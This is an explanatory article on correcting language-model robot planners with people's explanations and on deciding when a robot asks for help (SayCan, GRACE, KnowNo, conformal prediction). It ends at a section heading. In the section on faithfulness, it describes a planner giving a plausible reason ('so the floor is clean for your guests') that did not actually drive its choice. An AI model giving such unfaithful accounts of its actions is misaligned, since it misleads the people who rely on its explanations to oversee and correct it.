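# Using human explanations to correct language model plans, and generating explanations for actions people choose

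## Plans, corrections and explanations

A language model planner is a large language model that chooses or ranks the actions of a robot or software agent, usually from a text description of the situation. A large language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Everyday requests depend on unstated common sense, and these models learn some of it from their training text. They don't learn the facts of a particular household, so the people who live with such a robot will sometimes have to correct it, and one way is to explain why it is wrong. A model can also propose reasons for actions that people choose.

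*GRACE* (Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues, 2024), which uses people's reasons to adjust a model's predictions, gives the example of a household robot that can predict it should not vacuum during a party, but not whether it should vacuum before the guests come or after they leave. Suppose the party runs from three to six on a Saturday, and the robot gets out the vacuum cleaner at one.

### How a language model comes to plan for a robot

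Older robot planners needed a hand-written model of the task. *Large language model-based task planning for service robots* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an engineer lists every action with its preconditions and effects, then specifies the starting state and the goal. For example, vacuuming might require a clear floor and produce a clean one. This works as long as the list is complete and the environment doesn't change unexpectedly, but homes rarely meet either condition.

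A language model planner starts from text instead. *Hibikino-Musashi@Home 2026 Team Description Paper* (2026) describes one such planner for a robot that takes spoken commands. Speech recognition software turns the command into text, which the language model receives along with a description of the robot's role, information about the surroundings, and a list of 12 skills. For "Bring me the cup on the desk", the model picks "move", "find_obj" and "grasp", in that order.

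A model that writes freely can also propose things the robot has no way of doing. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, got around this with SayCan, a system in which the language model only scores a fixed list of skills. For each skill, SayCan multiplies two numbers:

$$p(\text{skill makes progress}) \propto p(\text{skill succeeds} \mid \text{current state}) \times p(\text{skill is a right next step} \mid \text{instruction})$$

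The first number comes from a separate network that learned from practice how often each skill succeeds in a given state. The language model supplies the second. Suppose the instruction is "get the house ready for the guests" and, to use invented numbers, the language model gives 0.5 to "vacuum the living room" and 0.3 to "pick up the toys". With toys all over the floor, vacuuming has a 0.4 chance of success and picking up toys has a 0.9 chance. The products are 0.20 and 0.27, so the robot picks up the toys first. SayCan then adds that step to the text and scores the list again. Vacuuming now scores highest because the floor is clear. The process repeats until the highest-scoring option is "done". In tests on 101 tasks with a real kitchen robot, adding the success estimates nearly doubled performance over baselines without them.

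Neither the language model's score nor the success estimate changes if a baby is asleep next door. The score depends only on the instruction and the steps so far, and the robot can vacuum just as well with a baby sleeping nearby.

The main alternative to ranking skills is to have the model write a program. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes programs that combine perception and control functions and can use loops and conditions. For example, a program can check whether guests are in the room and, if so, pause the vacuum cleaner. Both approaches still depend on the robot's skills and its ability to observe when a step is finished.

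However the plan is produced, a separate controller has to move the robot's motors. In many current systems this controller is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot movements. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes Google's robot planner as planning the steps and leaving the movement to any such controller.

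Planning and carrying out a plan can fail separately, which matters for corrections. *PAIR* (Pyo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested both in a simulated smart home, on 40 tasks drawn from a survey of what people would ask a robot to do. No combination of planner and learned controller finished any of 120 test episodes, and the planner never chose to wait, though it had that option. Pyo and colleagues then replaced the learned controllers with scripted movements that always succeed. The best of five planners still got through only 57.3% of its plan, on average, before the first step it failed to complete, and the other four ranged from 9.8% to 46.7%. With perfect plans and learned controllers (and no software access to the appliances), the figures were 6.3% and 9.2%. The controllers learned from only 340 human demonstrations, so these last figures probably understate what such controllers can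 do, but that limitation doesn't explain the planners' results.

A person can object to a robot's plan or to how the robot moves while carrying it out. For example, a parent who finds the robot vacuuming at one o'clock objects to the plan, not to how the robot steers.

### "Not now", "do it after six", "the baby is asleep"

A correction is anything a person supplies to change a model's predicted or planned action, with or without a reason. The parent could say "not now", which is a bare correction. "Do it after six" is an instruction, since it names what to do instead. "The baby is asleep" is a human explanation, which is a person's statement of why an action is right or wrong in a situation. Any of these should stop the vacuum cleaner, but they differ greatly in what the robot can do with them afterwards.

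Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, have a neat way to make the difference exact. They describe a situation by its features and suppose that the person attaches a weight $w$ to each one, positive for liked and negative for disliked. Every remark then has a sentiment $\zeta$ (how pleased or displeased the person sounds) and a set of features $f$ that it is about, and the robot looks for weights that make $f \cdot w$ come out close to $\zeta$. The work is all in choosing $f$:

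- For praise or criticism, $f$ covers every feature of what the robot just did. "Not now" puts one unit of displeasure on the noise, the room, the hour and the coming party all at once, and the robot can't tell which of them is to blame.
- For an instruction, $f$ covers the features of the action that the person names, here vacuuming in the evening with the guests gone. That is one more data point, with the same ambiguity.
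- For a description, $f$ is just the feature mentioned. Sumers and colleagues use "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen", which attaches the dislike to the kitchen and nothing else.

"The baby is asleep" is harder than the kitchen sentence because the parent mentions no preference. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021) defines an explanation as language that relates a situation, the agent's behaviour and the structure of the task. By that definition, "the oven is silver" normally explains nothing. "The baby is asleep" counts only because vacuum cleaners are loud and noise wakes babies, and the parent states neither premise. A language model can plausibly supply these premises, while a regression over a fixed list of features cannot, and this is a good part of the reason for pairing explanations with language model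 planners.

If the robot does fill in the premises, the reach of each remark looks like this:

| What the parent says at one | Run the blender now? | Fold laundry now? | Vacuum tomorrow at one, baby awake? | Vacuum another day at half past six, baby asleep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not now" | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear |
| "Do it after six" | unclear | unclear | unclear | yes, wrongly |
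| "The baby is asleep" | no | yes | yes | no |

The last column is the worrying one, because a robot that keeps "after six" as a standing rule will still follow it on a day when the baby goes to sleep late.

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a learning system generalises by the reason it receives, using simulated agents that had to pick the odd object out of a group. During training, the right object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so choosing by any of the three earned the reward. In the test, a different object stood out on each feature. Agents trained without explanations mostly chose by colour, the easiest feature. Other agents received the same rewards along with explanations that mentioned only one feature, and they chose by that feature more than 85% of the time, whichever feature it was. This is strong evidence that explanations can determine how a system generalises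 when the rewards fit several features equally well. It is weaker evidence about the parent, who has one sentence and a robot that is already running, because the agents learned from program-written explanations over a very large number of training steps.

The explanation has a cost too: it doesn't contain a time. A robot that hears only "the baby is asleep" might start again at two, when the nap ends, which may or may not be what the parent had in mind. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, worked out when the trade is worth making. They imagine a speaker teaching a listener to pick mushrooms, where the speaker can either name one mushroom (an instruction) or give the value of one feature, such as "blue is worth −2" (a description). The listener will then make $H$ choices, of which the speaker can see only the first. The speaker values a remark at

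$$U = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right) U_{\text{future}}$$

where $U_{\text{present}}$ is the expected reward from the choice at hand and $U_{\text{future}}$ the average over choices still to come. At $H = 1$ the second term vanishes, and in simulation instructions earned the highest reward possible. As $H$ grew, descriptions overtook them. So a parent who plans to stand next to the robot all day can get by with orders, and a parent who is about to leave the house should give the reason.

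This result is partly due to the listener being literal. When the mushroom it has heard about isn't there, it picks at random. Sumers and colleagues also model a listener that infers what preferences would have led someone to give that instruction, and so learns more than the instruction states. A robot told "do it after six" could likewise try to infer why the person chose that time.

People use more than one form of feedback. In the 2020 experiment, 104 pairs played a game in which a learner steered a robot and a teacher, who could see what each object was worth, sent advice. Praise or criticism appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptions in 34% and instructions in only 6%. Teachers tended to describe early on and switch to simple approval as the learner improved. Instructions were probably rare because spelling out the best route in this game was tedious, whereas an instruction like "Do it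 after six" is easy to give.

### Reason to action, and action to reason

In the work described so far, a person supplies a reason and the planner changes its plan. People were trying this well before language models. In the 1990s Huffman and Laird, in *Flexibly Instructable Agents*, built Instructo-Soar, an agent that learned new tasks from natural language instructions by working out for itself why each one made sense. Cantrell, Talamadupula and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me When and Why to Do It!*, demonstrated a robot planner that took in new information from speech while it was running. *Learning from Explanations with Neural Execution Tree* (2019) credits Srivastava and colleagues (2017) with first showing that written explanations help to train classifiers (programs that sort examples into categories). Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018), in *Training Classifiers with Natural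 Language Explanations*, found that people who explained their labels could train comparable classifiers 5 to 100 times faster than people who only gave labels. Around the time of SayCan, Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, turned sentences into changes to the cost function that a robot's planner minimises. On tasks where the original planner had failed, the success rate was 81% with one correction and 93% with two.

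A model can also work in the other direction, from an action to a reason for it. Suppose the parent moves the vacuuming from one o'clock to half past six in the robot's app without saying anything. This is a given action, meaning an action or set of action scores that a person has specified and the model has to explain. The model's answer is a post-hoc explanation, one produced after the action is fixed. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (Hunt, Ramchurn and Soorati, 2024) lists explanation among the main uses of language from robot to human, but it refers to robots explaining their own behaviour, whereas here the model explains the parent's.

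This direction is harder, however good the model is, because many reasons can fit the same action. Sumers and colleagues make the same point about learning preferences from behaviour, where different sets of preferences will often explain the same choices. The parent may have moved the vacuuming to half past six to avoid waking the baby, or because guests drop crumbs and there is no sense in vacuuming twice. Both reasons explain the new time, but they can lead to different actions later. If there is no party the next Saturday and the baby is asleep at one, a robot that decided the reason was crumbs will start the vacuum cleaner anyway.

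### Two standards of truth

When the robot gives a reason, what would make it true? The answer depends on who chose the action.

If the model chose the action, the explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it matches what produced the action in the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and warns that a system trained on human-written explanations will learn to write plausible ones, with no guarantee that they are faithful. Suppose the parent asks why the robot is vacuuming at one, and it answers "so that the floor is clean for your guests". That is a good reason, but if someone deletes the party from the text description and the planner still chooses one o'clock, the party probably didn't drive the choice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026)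 points out that nobody can observe the model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy that relies on assumptions, and the results can differ between models and tasks.

A system like SayCan does a little better than this. The two scores it gives each skill actually determined its choice between vacuuming and picking up toys, and anyone can read them. But the reason the language model gave vacuuming 0.5 rather than 0.2 is still hidden inside the network.

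If a person chose the action, the explanation has to match that person's reason, and nothing inside the model can show whether it does. "You moved it because guests drop crumbs" is false if the parent was thinking of the baby, even if it sounds sensible and accurately reports the model's best guess. The obvious check is to ask the parent, which is far easier than looking inside a neural network but requires the parent to be available and willing to answer.

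Both standards can apply to the same case. Suppose the parent explains about the baby, the planner moves the vacuuming to half past six, and a grandparent asks the robot why it isn't vacuuming. The planner chose the new time, so the answer has to be faithful, and if the parent's remark changed the plan, a faithful answer has to mention it. "Evenings are better for vacuuming" would satisfy the grandparent but would be false by both standards.

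## When the model's own prediction is enough and when to ask a person

On the Saturday of the party, the parent happened to be in the room when the robot got out the vacuum cleaner. On other days, the robot has to either act on its own prediction or go and ask someone. Asking about every action would save nobody any work, but the robot will eventually wake the baby if it never asks. To decide when to ask, it needs a prediction of how people will feel about an action and some way to tell when that prediction is unreliable.

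### Scoring an action

SayCan's scores leave out how people will feel about an action. In *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, Zhang and Soh (2023) ask language models about people's reactions directly. They describe a scene, such as a living room with six people and their distances from the robot, and ask whether it would be socially appropriate for the robot to vacuum there. The model answers with one of five letters, from A for "very inappropriate" to E for "very appropriate". Zhang and Soh read the probability the model gives to each letter instead of taking only the most likely one. They use single letters because a longer answer tends to get a lower probability merely for being longer.

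Doğan and colleagues use the same method in GRACE. They turn the five probabilities into an appropriateness score, a rating from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), by taking the weighted mean:

$$\hat{s} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p_k$$

Suppose the model gives the ratings 1 to 5 the probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The score is 0.1 + 0.4 + 1.2 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 3.0. If it instead gives probability 0.5 to a rating of 1 and 0.5 to a rating of 5, the score is still 0.5 + 2.5 = 3.0. But the variance, $\sum_k p_k (k - \hat{s})^2$, is 1.2 in the first case and 4.0 in the second. If these probabilities reflect what people think, most people in the first case have no strong view. In the second, half think the action is fine and half think it's terrible, so nobody holds the neutral view that a score of 3.0 suggests.

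Zhang and Soh used MANNERS-DB, a set of simulated household scenes in which 15 people rated each robot action, to check whether the probabilities reflect what people think. The average scores from text-davinci-003, a variant of GPT-3.5, were about as accurate as those of a network trained on these ratings, with a root mean square error (RMSE, the typical distance between predicted and human scores) of 0.74 against the network's 0.76. The models matched the spread of people's ratings less well. Entropy, which is higher when probability is more spread out, was 0.65 times the human level for text-davinci-003 and 1.28 times for FLAN-T5, a smaller open model. Text-davinci-003's variance would therefore be too low to reflect how much people disagree, and FLAN-T5's would be too high.

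The overall error also doesn't show how poor the predictions for vacuuming were. When Zhang and Soh reduced the ratings to acceptable or not, text-davinci-003 agreed with the majority in 96% of scenes for carrying small objects, but in only 56% for vacuuming. Nearly all its mistakes on vacuuming were approvals, and most people found about half of the vacuuming it approved unacceptable. Zhang and Soh looked through 89 failures on vacuuming and mopping and found 56 in which the robot would plainly invade someone's personal space. When asked directly whether it would, both models answered wrongly all 56 times. When prompted to reason step by step, text-davinci-003 got 15 right. In one of its wrong answers, it stated that the nearest person was 0.53 metres away but concluded that a working area of 2 metres wouldn't reach them. Both models date from 2022, and current ones would probably do better.

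### A gate that predicts disagreement

Doğan and colleagues don't use the model's own spread to decide when to ask. The first stage of GRACE is a gate that tries to predict whether people would agree with each other. They build it in three steps:

1. For every scene in their data, they compute the variance of people's scores for each action. A scene with nine possible actions gives nine variances.
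2. K-means++, a standard clustering algorithm, sorts the scenes into two groups by these variances. Scenes in the low-variance group count as certain. The others are uncertain scenes, in which people give widely different appropriateness scores to the same actions.
3. A new scene in somebody's home comes without any ratings, so a classifier has to guess its group from features such as the number of people present, which way they face and whether music is playing.

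The robot acts on the language model's scores unless the scene is uncertain, in which case it asks a person for an explanation and a second network uses that explanation to correct the scores.

The third step barely works. Doğan and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages a classifier's accuracy on certain scenes and its accuracy on uncertain scenes, so random guessing scores 0.5. The best of six kinds of classifier reached 0.64 on MANNERSDB and about 0.55 on MANNERSDB+, a larger dataset with more robots. People did no better when they guessed whether others would agree about a scene. Nine evaluators averaged 0.50 on MANNERSDB, and eleven averaged 0.45 on MANNERSDB+.

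The labels may be as much of a problem as the classifiers. MANNERSDB has 14.73 annotators per scene on average, but MANNERSDB+ has only 3.08, and three people give a very poor estimate of variance. If an action splits people evenly between 1 and 5, three people picked at random will all give it the same score one time in four, and its variance will be measured as zero. With fifteen people, this happens about once in 16,000 times. Pooling nine actions helps a little, though the same few people rated all nine. Doğan and colleagues also suspect that there were too few annotators and suggest using more. If they are right, 0.55 may underestimate the classifier, because a correct prediction counts as an error when the label is wrong.

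For now, though, a household would gain little from such a gate. Suppose that 40 of 100 scenes are uncertain and the gate classifies 55% of each group correctly. The robot then asks 49 questions, 22 in uncertain scenes and 27 in scenes where everyone would have agreed. In the other 18 uncertain scenes, it goes ahead without asking. A robot that tossed a coin would ask 50 questions, 20 of them useful. If the gate classified 64% of each group correctly, the robot would ask about 26 useful questions and 22 needless ones, which is better but still annoying.

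*PACT*, a method for robots that ask questions while assisting people, comes with a formula for how much this matters. *PACT* (2026) defines clarification utility as

$$U = \frac{\text{Acc}}{1 + \text{AskRate}}$$

where Acc is the share of steps on which the robot gave the right help and AskRate is the number of questions per step. In the invented household, suppose the planner is always right in certain scenes, right half the time in uncertain ones, and always right after asking. Without any questions it scores 0.80. With the 0.55 gate it gets 91 scenes right at the price of 49 questions, and scores 0.61. Even a perfect gate scores only 0.71, because the formula counts each question as an extra step on which the robot achieved nothing. That seems about right for the choice of a mug and much too harsh for waking a baby.

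Well-timed questions can help. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) reports that, in simulated tasks that a robot and a person had to plan together, a robot that never asked questions succeeded in 71% of simple tasks and 40% of complex ones. A robot that chose when to ask succeeded every time, as did one that asked exhaustively.

A better classifier wouldn't solve another problem, which is that the model can be wrong even when people agree. GPT-4o's RMSE on MANNERSDB+ was 1.54 in uncertain scenes and 1.28 in certain ones, and four other models showed a similar gap. Part of the gap comes from the disagreement itself, because when people split evenly between 1 and 5, even the best single prediction, 3, is off by 2 for everyone. But in certain scenes, where people largely agree, the error of 1.28 is still larger than the distance from "neutral" to "appropriate". Agreement among people is therefore weak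 evidence that the model's prediction matches their ratings, but GRACE's gate relies on it alone.

### Asking when the model is unsure

The other approach is to look at the model's own uncertainty about the case at hand. The raw probabilities can't settle this, since a model may give 0.9 to a wrong answer. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, deal with the problem in a system called KnowNo, which uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold for the model's probabilities by checking them against cases with known answers. The user first picks a tolerable failure rate $\epsilon$, say 0.15. The rest goes as follows:

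1. The language model writes four possible next steps, and KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then has to pick a letter, and KnowNo reads off the probability of each one, much as Zhang and Soh do.
2. Before the robot goes into service, a person marks the right option in 400 example scenarios. For each example, KnowNo computes $\kappa_i = 1 - p(\text{right option})$, which is large when the model gave the right answer little probability.
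3. KnowNo sorts these $N = 400$ values and takes the one at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$, here the 341st. Call it $\hat{q}$.
4. In a new situation, KnowNo keeps every option whose probability is at least $1 - \hat{q}$.
5. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose from what is left, and the person stops the robot if the right option isn't there.

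Suppose $\hat{q}$ is 0.80, so the robot keeps options with a probability of 0.20 or more. On Saturday the model gives 0.45 to vacuuming at one, 0.35 to vacuuming after the guests leave, and 0.20 to the other three options together. The robot keeps the first two options, so it asks. If the first two probabilities had been 0.85 and 0.10, it would have kept only the first option and started vacuuming.

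The guarantee is that the right option stays on the list in at least a fraction $1 - \epsilon$ of new situations. If a new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its $\kappa$ is equally likely to take any rank among the 401 values. The chance that it's no larger than the 341st is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85%, and whenever that happens the right option is on the list. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor. A bad model gets a lower threshold and longer lists, so the robot asks more often. Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter threshold, because an unlucky draw of 400 examples could otherwise break the guarantee. For plans with several steps, they give each example the probability of its worst step, so that the guarantee covers the whole plan.

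In tests with a real robot in an office kitchen, with a target success rate of 85%, KnowNo reached a correct plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. A simpler method, which adds up the options' probabilities until they pass a fixed total, needed help in 81% of trials to match that success rate. Without help, 62% of plans were correct. When Ren and colleagues swapped in GPT-3.5, which was oddly biased toward options D and E, the success rate held but the help rate rose to 86%. In a multi-step task of sorting toy food, with a target of only 75%, the robot asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. KnowNo's guarantee is real, but meeting it takes a good deal of people's time.

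The robot also gets rather little information in return for that time. A parent who picks "after the guests leave" from KnowNo's list has only given an instruction, whereas GRACE asks for an explanation.

The two approaches also ask in different places, even if both work perfectly:

| Case | Do people agree? | Model's probabilities | Gate based on people's disagreement | Threshold on the model's probabilities |
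|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum during the party | yes, it's wrong | nearly all on "no" | acts | acts |
| Vacuum before or after the party | no | nearly all on "before" | asks | acts |
| Put an unusual pan in the dishwasher | yes, it's fine | split | acts | asks |
| Vacuum right next to someone's feet | yes, it's wrong | nearly all on "go ahead" | acts | acts |

The last row is the dangerous one. Conformal prediction limits how often it happens, because confident mistakes among the 400 examples lower the threshold until the robot asks about almost everything. But the limit applies to the average over all situations, so a robot with a 15% failure rate could be right every time about mugs and still be wrong most of the time about naps.

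### Where the guarantee stops

*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) points out that KnowNo limits the risk of failure without verifying any individual action, and that when an instruction is ambiguous, the robot cannot check which meaning the person intended. The limit therefore depends on assumptions. Ren and colleagues list several: the text must describe the relevant objects, the robot must be able to carry out the plan it chooses, and the person must answer correctly (asking to check a doubtful correction is a different problem). New situations must also resemble the earlier ones.

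That last assumption is easily broken in a home. A family that labelled its 400 examples before the baby was born has a threshold set for a household that has since changed. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) tests a system that translates instructions into logical formulas with the same kind of guarantee. With a target of 95%, the system's success rate fell to 79.5% on scenarios unlike the calibration examples. Even so, its help rate there was only 0.37%.

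The model can change as well as the home. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) covers cases where the tasks stay the same but the procedure that produces the scores changes after calibration. The old threshold then no longer has a guarantee. A household that uses an online provider's model may not know that it needs to calibrate again.

Researchers have since worked on two of KnowNo's weaknesses, that it asks for help too often and that it assumes the robot can do what it plans. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, train the language model to need less help. During training, they penalise the model whenever both the right action and a wrong one pass the threshold, because the robot would then ask an unnecessary question. They tested a small model, Gemma3-1B, on grid-world tasks such as fetching a coloured ball, with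 a target of 95%. The untrained model was confidently wrong so often that it needed help at every step. Ordinary training on the tasks reduced this to 12.7% of steps, and adding the penalty reduced it to 9.7%. The penalty also raised the share of tasks finished without help from 41.2% to 49.8%. Most of the gain thus came from making the model better at the tasks, and it's unclear how much of the rest would carry over to a real kitchen.

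Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop the assumption that the controller can carry out any plan. Their system samples several movements from the robot's controller, and a second network predicts what each would lead to. A vision-language model, which handles images as well as text, then describes the predicted outcomes in words and chooses among them, with "none of the above" as an extra option. Conformal prediction again determines which options remain. If one outcome remains, the robot acts, and if several do, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, clarifying the request won't help, so the robot asks the person to step in and show it the movement. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over earlier methods that leave the model's probabilities uncalibrated. The type of request also matters to the parent,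 who can answer "Which rug did you mean?" in a second but might need an afternoon to teach a robot to get a vacuum cleaner over the edge of a rug.

Both systems ask for help because the model is uncertain. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) instead train a robot on records of past interventions, so that it asks when help is likely to improve the outcome, which depends on the person as well as the robot. In exploration missions with a human supervisor, this approach reduced unnecessary alerts and supported novices better without making experts do worse.

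Recent language models also ask questions without these methods, but how often they ask depends heavily on the model. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested models on placing pieces according to someone's instructions. When the pieces were described in text, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification in 1.6% of turns, GPT-5 in 23.8% and GPT-5.5 in 8.8%. All three asked more when their own probabilities were more spread out. But a household that moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 would get far fewer questions without having chosen to, whereas a calibrated threshold lets people set the failure rate themselves.

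### Average opinion and what one person wants

GRACE's figures come from 2024 models, and newer ones are much better at predicting social norms. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues combined 37 behaviours with 15 places to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. They had 555 Americans rate how appropriate the scenarios were from 0 to 9, with about 40 ratings per scenario. GPT-4.5's estimates differed from the average ratings by a mean of 0.68 points, which was closer than any of the 555 people came with their own ratings. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each did better than at least 96% of the people.

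The models had to estimate the average rating, while the people gave their own opinions, so this result is a weak reason to stop asking people. Someone who rates a behaviour 8 when the average is 5 has an error of 3 by this measure, even if 8 is exactly what they think. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a rating of appropriateness is really a person's estimate of a shared norm. That's plausible for belching in church, but much less so for vacuuming at one o'clock in the parent's own living room, where the model has to predict the parent's opinion. A newer model should therefore reduce GPT-4o's error in scenes where there is an agreed answer to learn, but for the even split between 1 and 5, a perfect estimate of the average is still 3.0.

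Asking several models and acting when they agree wouldn't be a safe substitute for asking a person, because the models' errors were correlated, with coefficients between 0.29 and 0.60. For example, three of the four models rated reading in church too low, probably because the human raters had hymns and prayers in mind.

Models' agreement with people also varies by task and by model, as Wachowiak and colleagues found across several studies of human-robot interaction. *InterSocialBench* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites that result and tests individual preferences with much newer models. It uses 210 domestic scenarios in which a companion robot could reasonably respond in several ways. If someone is upset but busy working, for instance, the robot could offer comfort or stay quietly nearby. A hundred people marked which actions they found appropriate or inappropriate and chose the one they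 would most like. Seven models, including GPT-5.6-sol, answered the same scenarios while playing 16 different personalities. For the same number of answers, people made 4.68 distinct choices per scenario, while the models made between 2.06 and 3.46.

The models' answers vary too little, even when the models are told to play different people, so the variety in their answers is a poor sign of how much people disagree. A robot that relied on it would treat many contested situations as settled. These results call for some caution because Xu and colleagues designed the scenarios to offer competing options and don't claim that the scenarios represent ordinary home life.

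Their results also show how well a model can predict people's choices without asking them. The most common answer from GPT-5.6-sol's 16 personalities matched a person's favourite action 41.0% of the time, against 10.3% for a random choice. The most popular human choice in each scenario would have matched 49.1%, which is the upper limit on these data for any method that gives everyone the same answer. The model was only about eight points below that limit, and exceeding it would require information about the individual person.

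A robot may not need to find the person's favourite action, however. GPT-5.6-sol chose an action the person had marked as inappropriate only 11.7% of the time. In one scenario, the robot has a low battery and a task coming up in 25 minutes. Of 17 people, 12 thought it would be fine for the robot to keep someone quiet company, though only one chose that first. For choices like this one, a robot that asked whenever preferences differ would ask constantly, so it makes more sense to save questions for actions someone might object to, such as vacuuming during a nap.

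Even when a person answers directly, their answer may soon change. Xu and colleagues showed each participant one scenario twice, and of the 99 with complete records, 56 chose a different action the second time. One repeat isn't enough to tell whether they had changed their minds or weren't paying attention.

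## Correcting predicted scores with a person's reasons

Suppose the gate sends the robot to the parent, who says that the baby is asleep. GRACE's second network then uses that sentence to correct the language model's nine scores. Doğan and colleagues trained this network on scores and reasons from the same people. They presented the system in May 2025 at ICRA, a robotics conference, and reported that reasons brought its predictions clearly closer to people's scores. The improvement is real, but it's hard to tell from their test how much of it a household would see.

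### Where the scores and reasons come from

Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes (2022) created MANNERSDB, the older of GRACE's two datasets, in *Mind Your Manners!*. They used a game engine to generate pictures of a living room with varying numbers of adults, children and animals in random positions, sometimes with music playing. A circle or an arrow in each picture marks where the robot will work. Crowdworkers scored the robot's possible actions, answered a check question about whether the picture contained a child or an animal, and explained their scores in a text box. One approved of cleaning an empty room and wrote, "Noise is not a problem, since the room is empty."

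People who scored the same picture often disagreed. Tjomsland and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in individual scores that comes from differences between pictures. Within the marked circle, it was 0.34 for mopping and 0.32 for vacuuming, but only 0.05 for carrying drinks. So about 95% of the variation for drinks came from people reacting differently to the same picture, which no system can predict from the picture alone. A person's own reason might help predict that part, which is probably the best argument for asking for one.

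MANNERSDB+ has 3,000 pictures, 1,000 for each of three robots, and covers nine actions. Doğan and colleagues write that the scores came from 9,238 annotators, but this must be the number of annotations, since 3,000 pictures with an average of 3.08 annotators each would have 9,240 annotations. *StARS* (Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same dataset and lists 9,238 annotations from 444 people, or about 21 each. The evidence for GRACE therefore comes from a few hundred people.

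### Turning a reason into seven numbers

GRACE's network takes only numbers, so each written reason has to become a short list of them. Doğan and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. One of them read 100 randomly chosen annotations and found nine recurring subjects: whether people are busy, whether they face the robot, safety, whether the robot faces people, the size of the working area, what the robot is capable of, how close it is to people, crowding, and noise.
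2. GPT-4o-mini labelled every reason once per subject, with the help of two examples. For the first subject, −1 means that people are busy, 1 means that they are available, and 0 means neither.
3. Doğan and colleagues dropped noise and whether people face the robot, because too few reasons mentioned them.
4. They rescaled the remaining seven labels, so that −1, 0 and 1 became 0, 0.5 and 1.

For the sentence "The baby is asleep and the robot is right next to the cot", the first number is 0 if being asleep counts as being busy. The number for distance is also 0, which stands for "too close", and the other five are 0.5. With the subjects in the order above, the reason becomes (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0.5).

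"I'm on a work call and the robot is right next to my desk" gives the same list. The list also can't include "until two o'clock", and it leaves out noise, which connects a vacuum cleaner to a nap, because noise is one of the two subjects that Doğan and colleagues dropped. The network can still pick up some of this connection. Because it learns from nine separate scores per person, it can learn that people who describe someone as busy tend to mark down vacuuming more than carrying small objects.

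To check GPT-4o-mini's labels, the person who had found the subjects labelled another 200 samples by hand. The two agreed 95.28% of the time, which is consistent with 1,715 matches among 1,800 labels (200 samples times nine subjects). Most of these labels were probably 0, because few people mention more than two or three subjects in one reason. If the average reason mentioned two, a program that always answered 0 would agree on 78% of labels, so the 95.28% is less impressive than it looks. And because the same person chose the subjects and checked the labels, the figure doesn't show whether another reader would have sorted the reasons the same way.

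### The network and what it minimises

The network receives 17 numbers: nine scores, seven numbers for the reason, and a switch. With the switch at 0, it corrects scores. At 1, it runs in reverse and proposes a reason for scores that a person has given. To correct scores, it works as follows:

1. One encoder (a group of layers that turns an input into a more useful set of numbers) processes the language model's nine scores, and another processes the reason.
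2. Shared layers combine the two results with the switch and reduce them to 32 numbers.
3. A shared decoder takes these 32 numbers and the switch, and passes its result to two output branches. One produces nine corrected scores, and the other produces seven numbers for the reason.

This design is a conditional autoencoder, where "conditional" refers to the switch. An ordinary autoencoder learns to reproduce its own input. GRACE's network also reproduces the reason, but it learns to correct the language model's predicted scores to match the scores the person gave.

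During training, the network minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.6 \cdot \text{MSE} + 0.4 \cdot \text{BCE}$$

where MSE is the mean squared error of the nine scores. BCE is the binary cross-entropy of the reason, which for a target $t$ and an output $p$ is $-[t \ln p + (1-t)\ln(1-p)]$, averaged over the seven numbers.

Suppose the language model scores vacuuming beside the cot at 3, the parent scores it at 1, and the network returns 2. Suppose each of the other eight corrected scores is off by half a point. On the 1-to-5 scale, the squared error is (1 + 8 × 0.25)/9 = 0.333. The reason has seven target values, two of 0 and five of 0.5. If the network returns 0.2 for each 0 and 0.5 for each 0.5, the cross-entropy is 0.223 for each 0 and 0.693 for each 0.5, or 0.559 on average. The loss is 0.6 × 0.333 + 0.4 × 0.559 = 0.424.

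Nearly half of that loss cannot be removed, because a target of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.693 even when the output is exactly right. Reproducing the reason perfectly would lower the loss only to 0.398, whereas getting the score for vacuuming right would lower it to 0.357. At least in this example, improving the scores would reduce the loss much more than improving the reason.

### How much the scores improve

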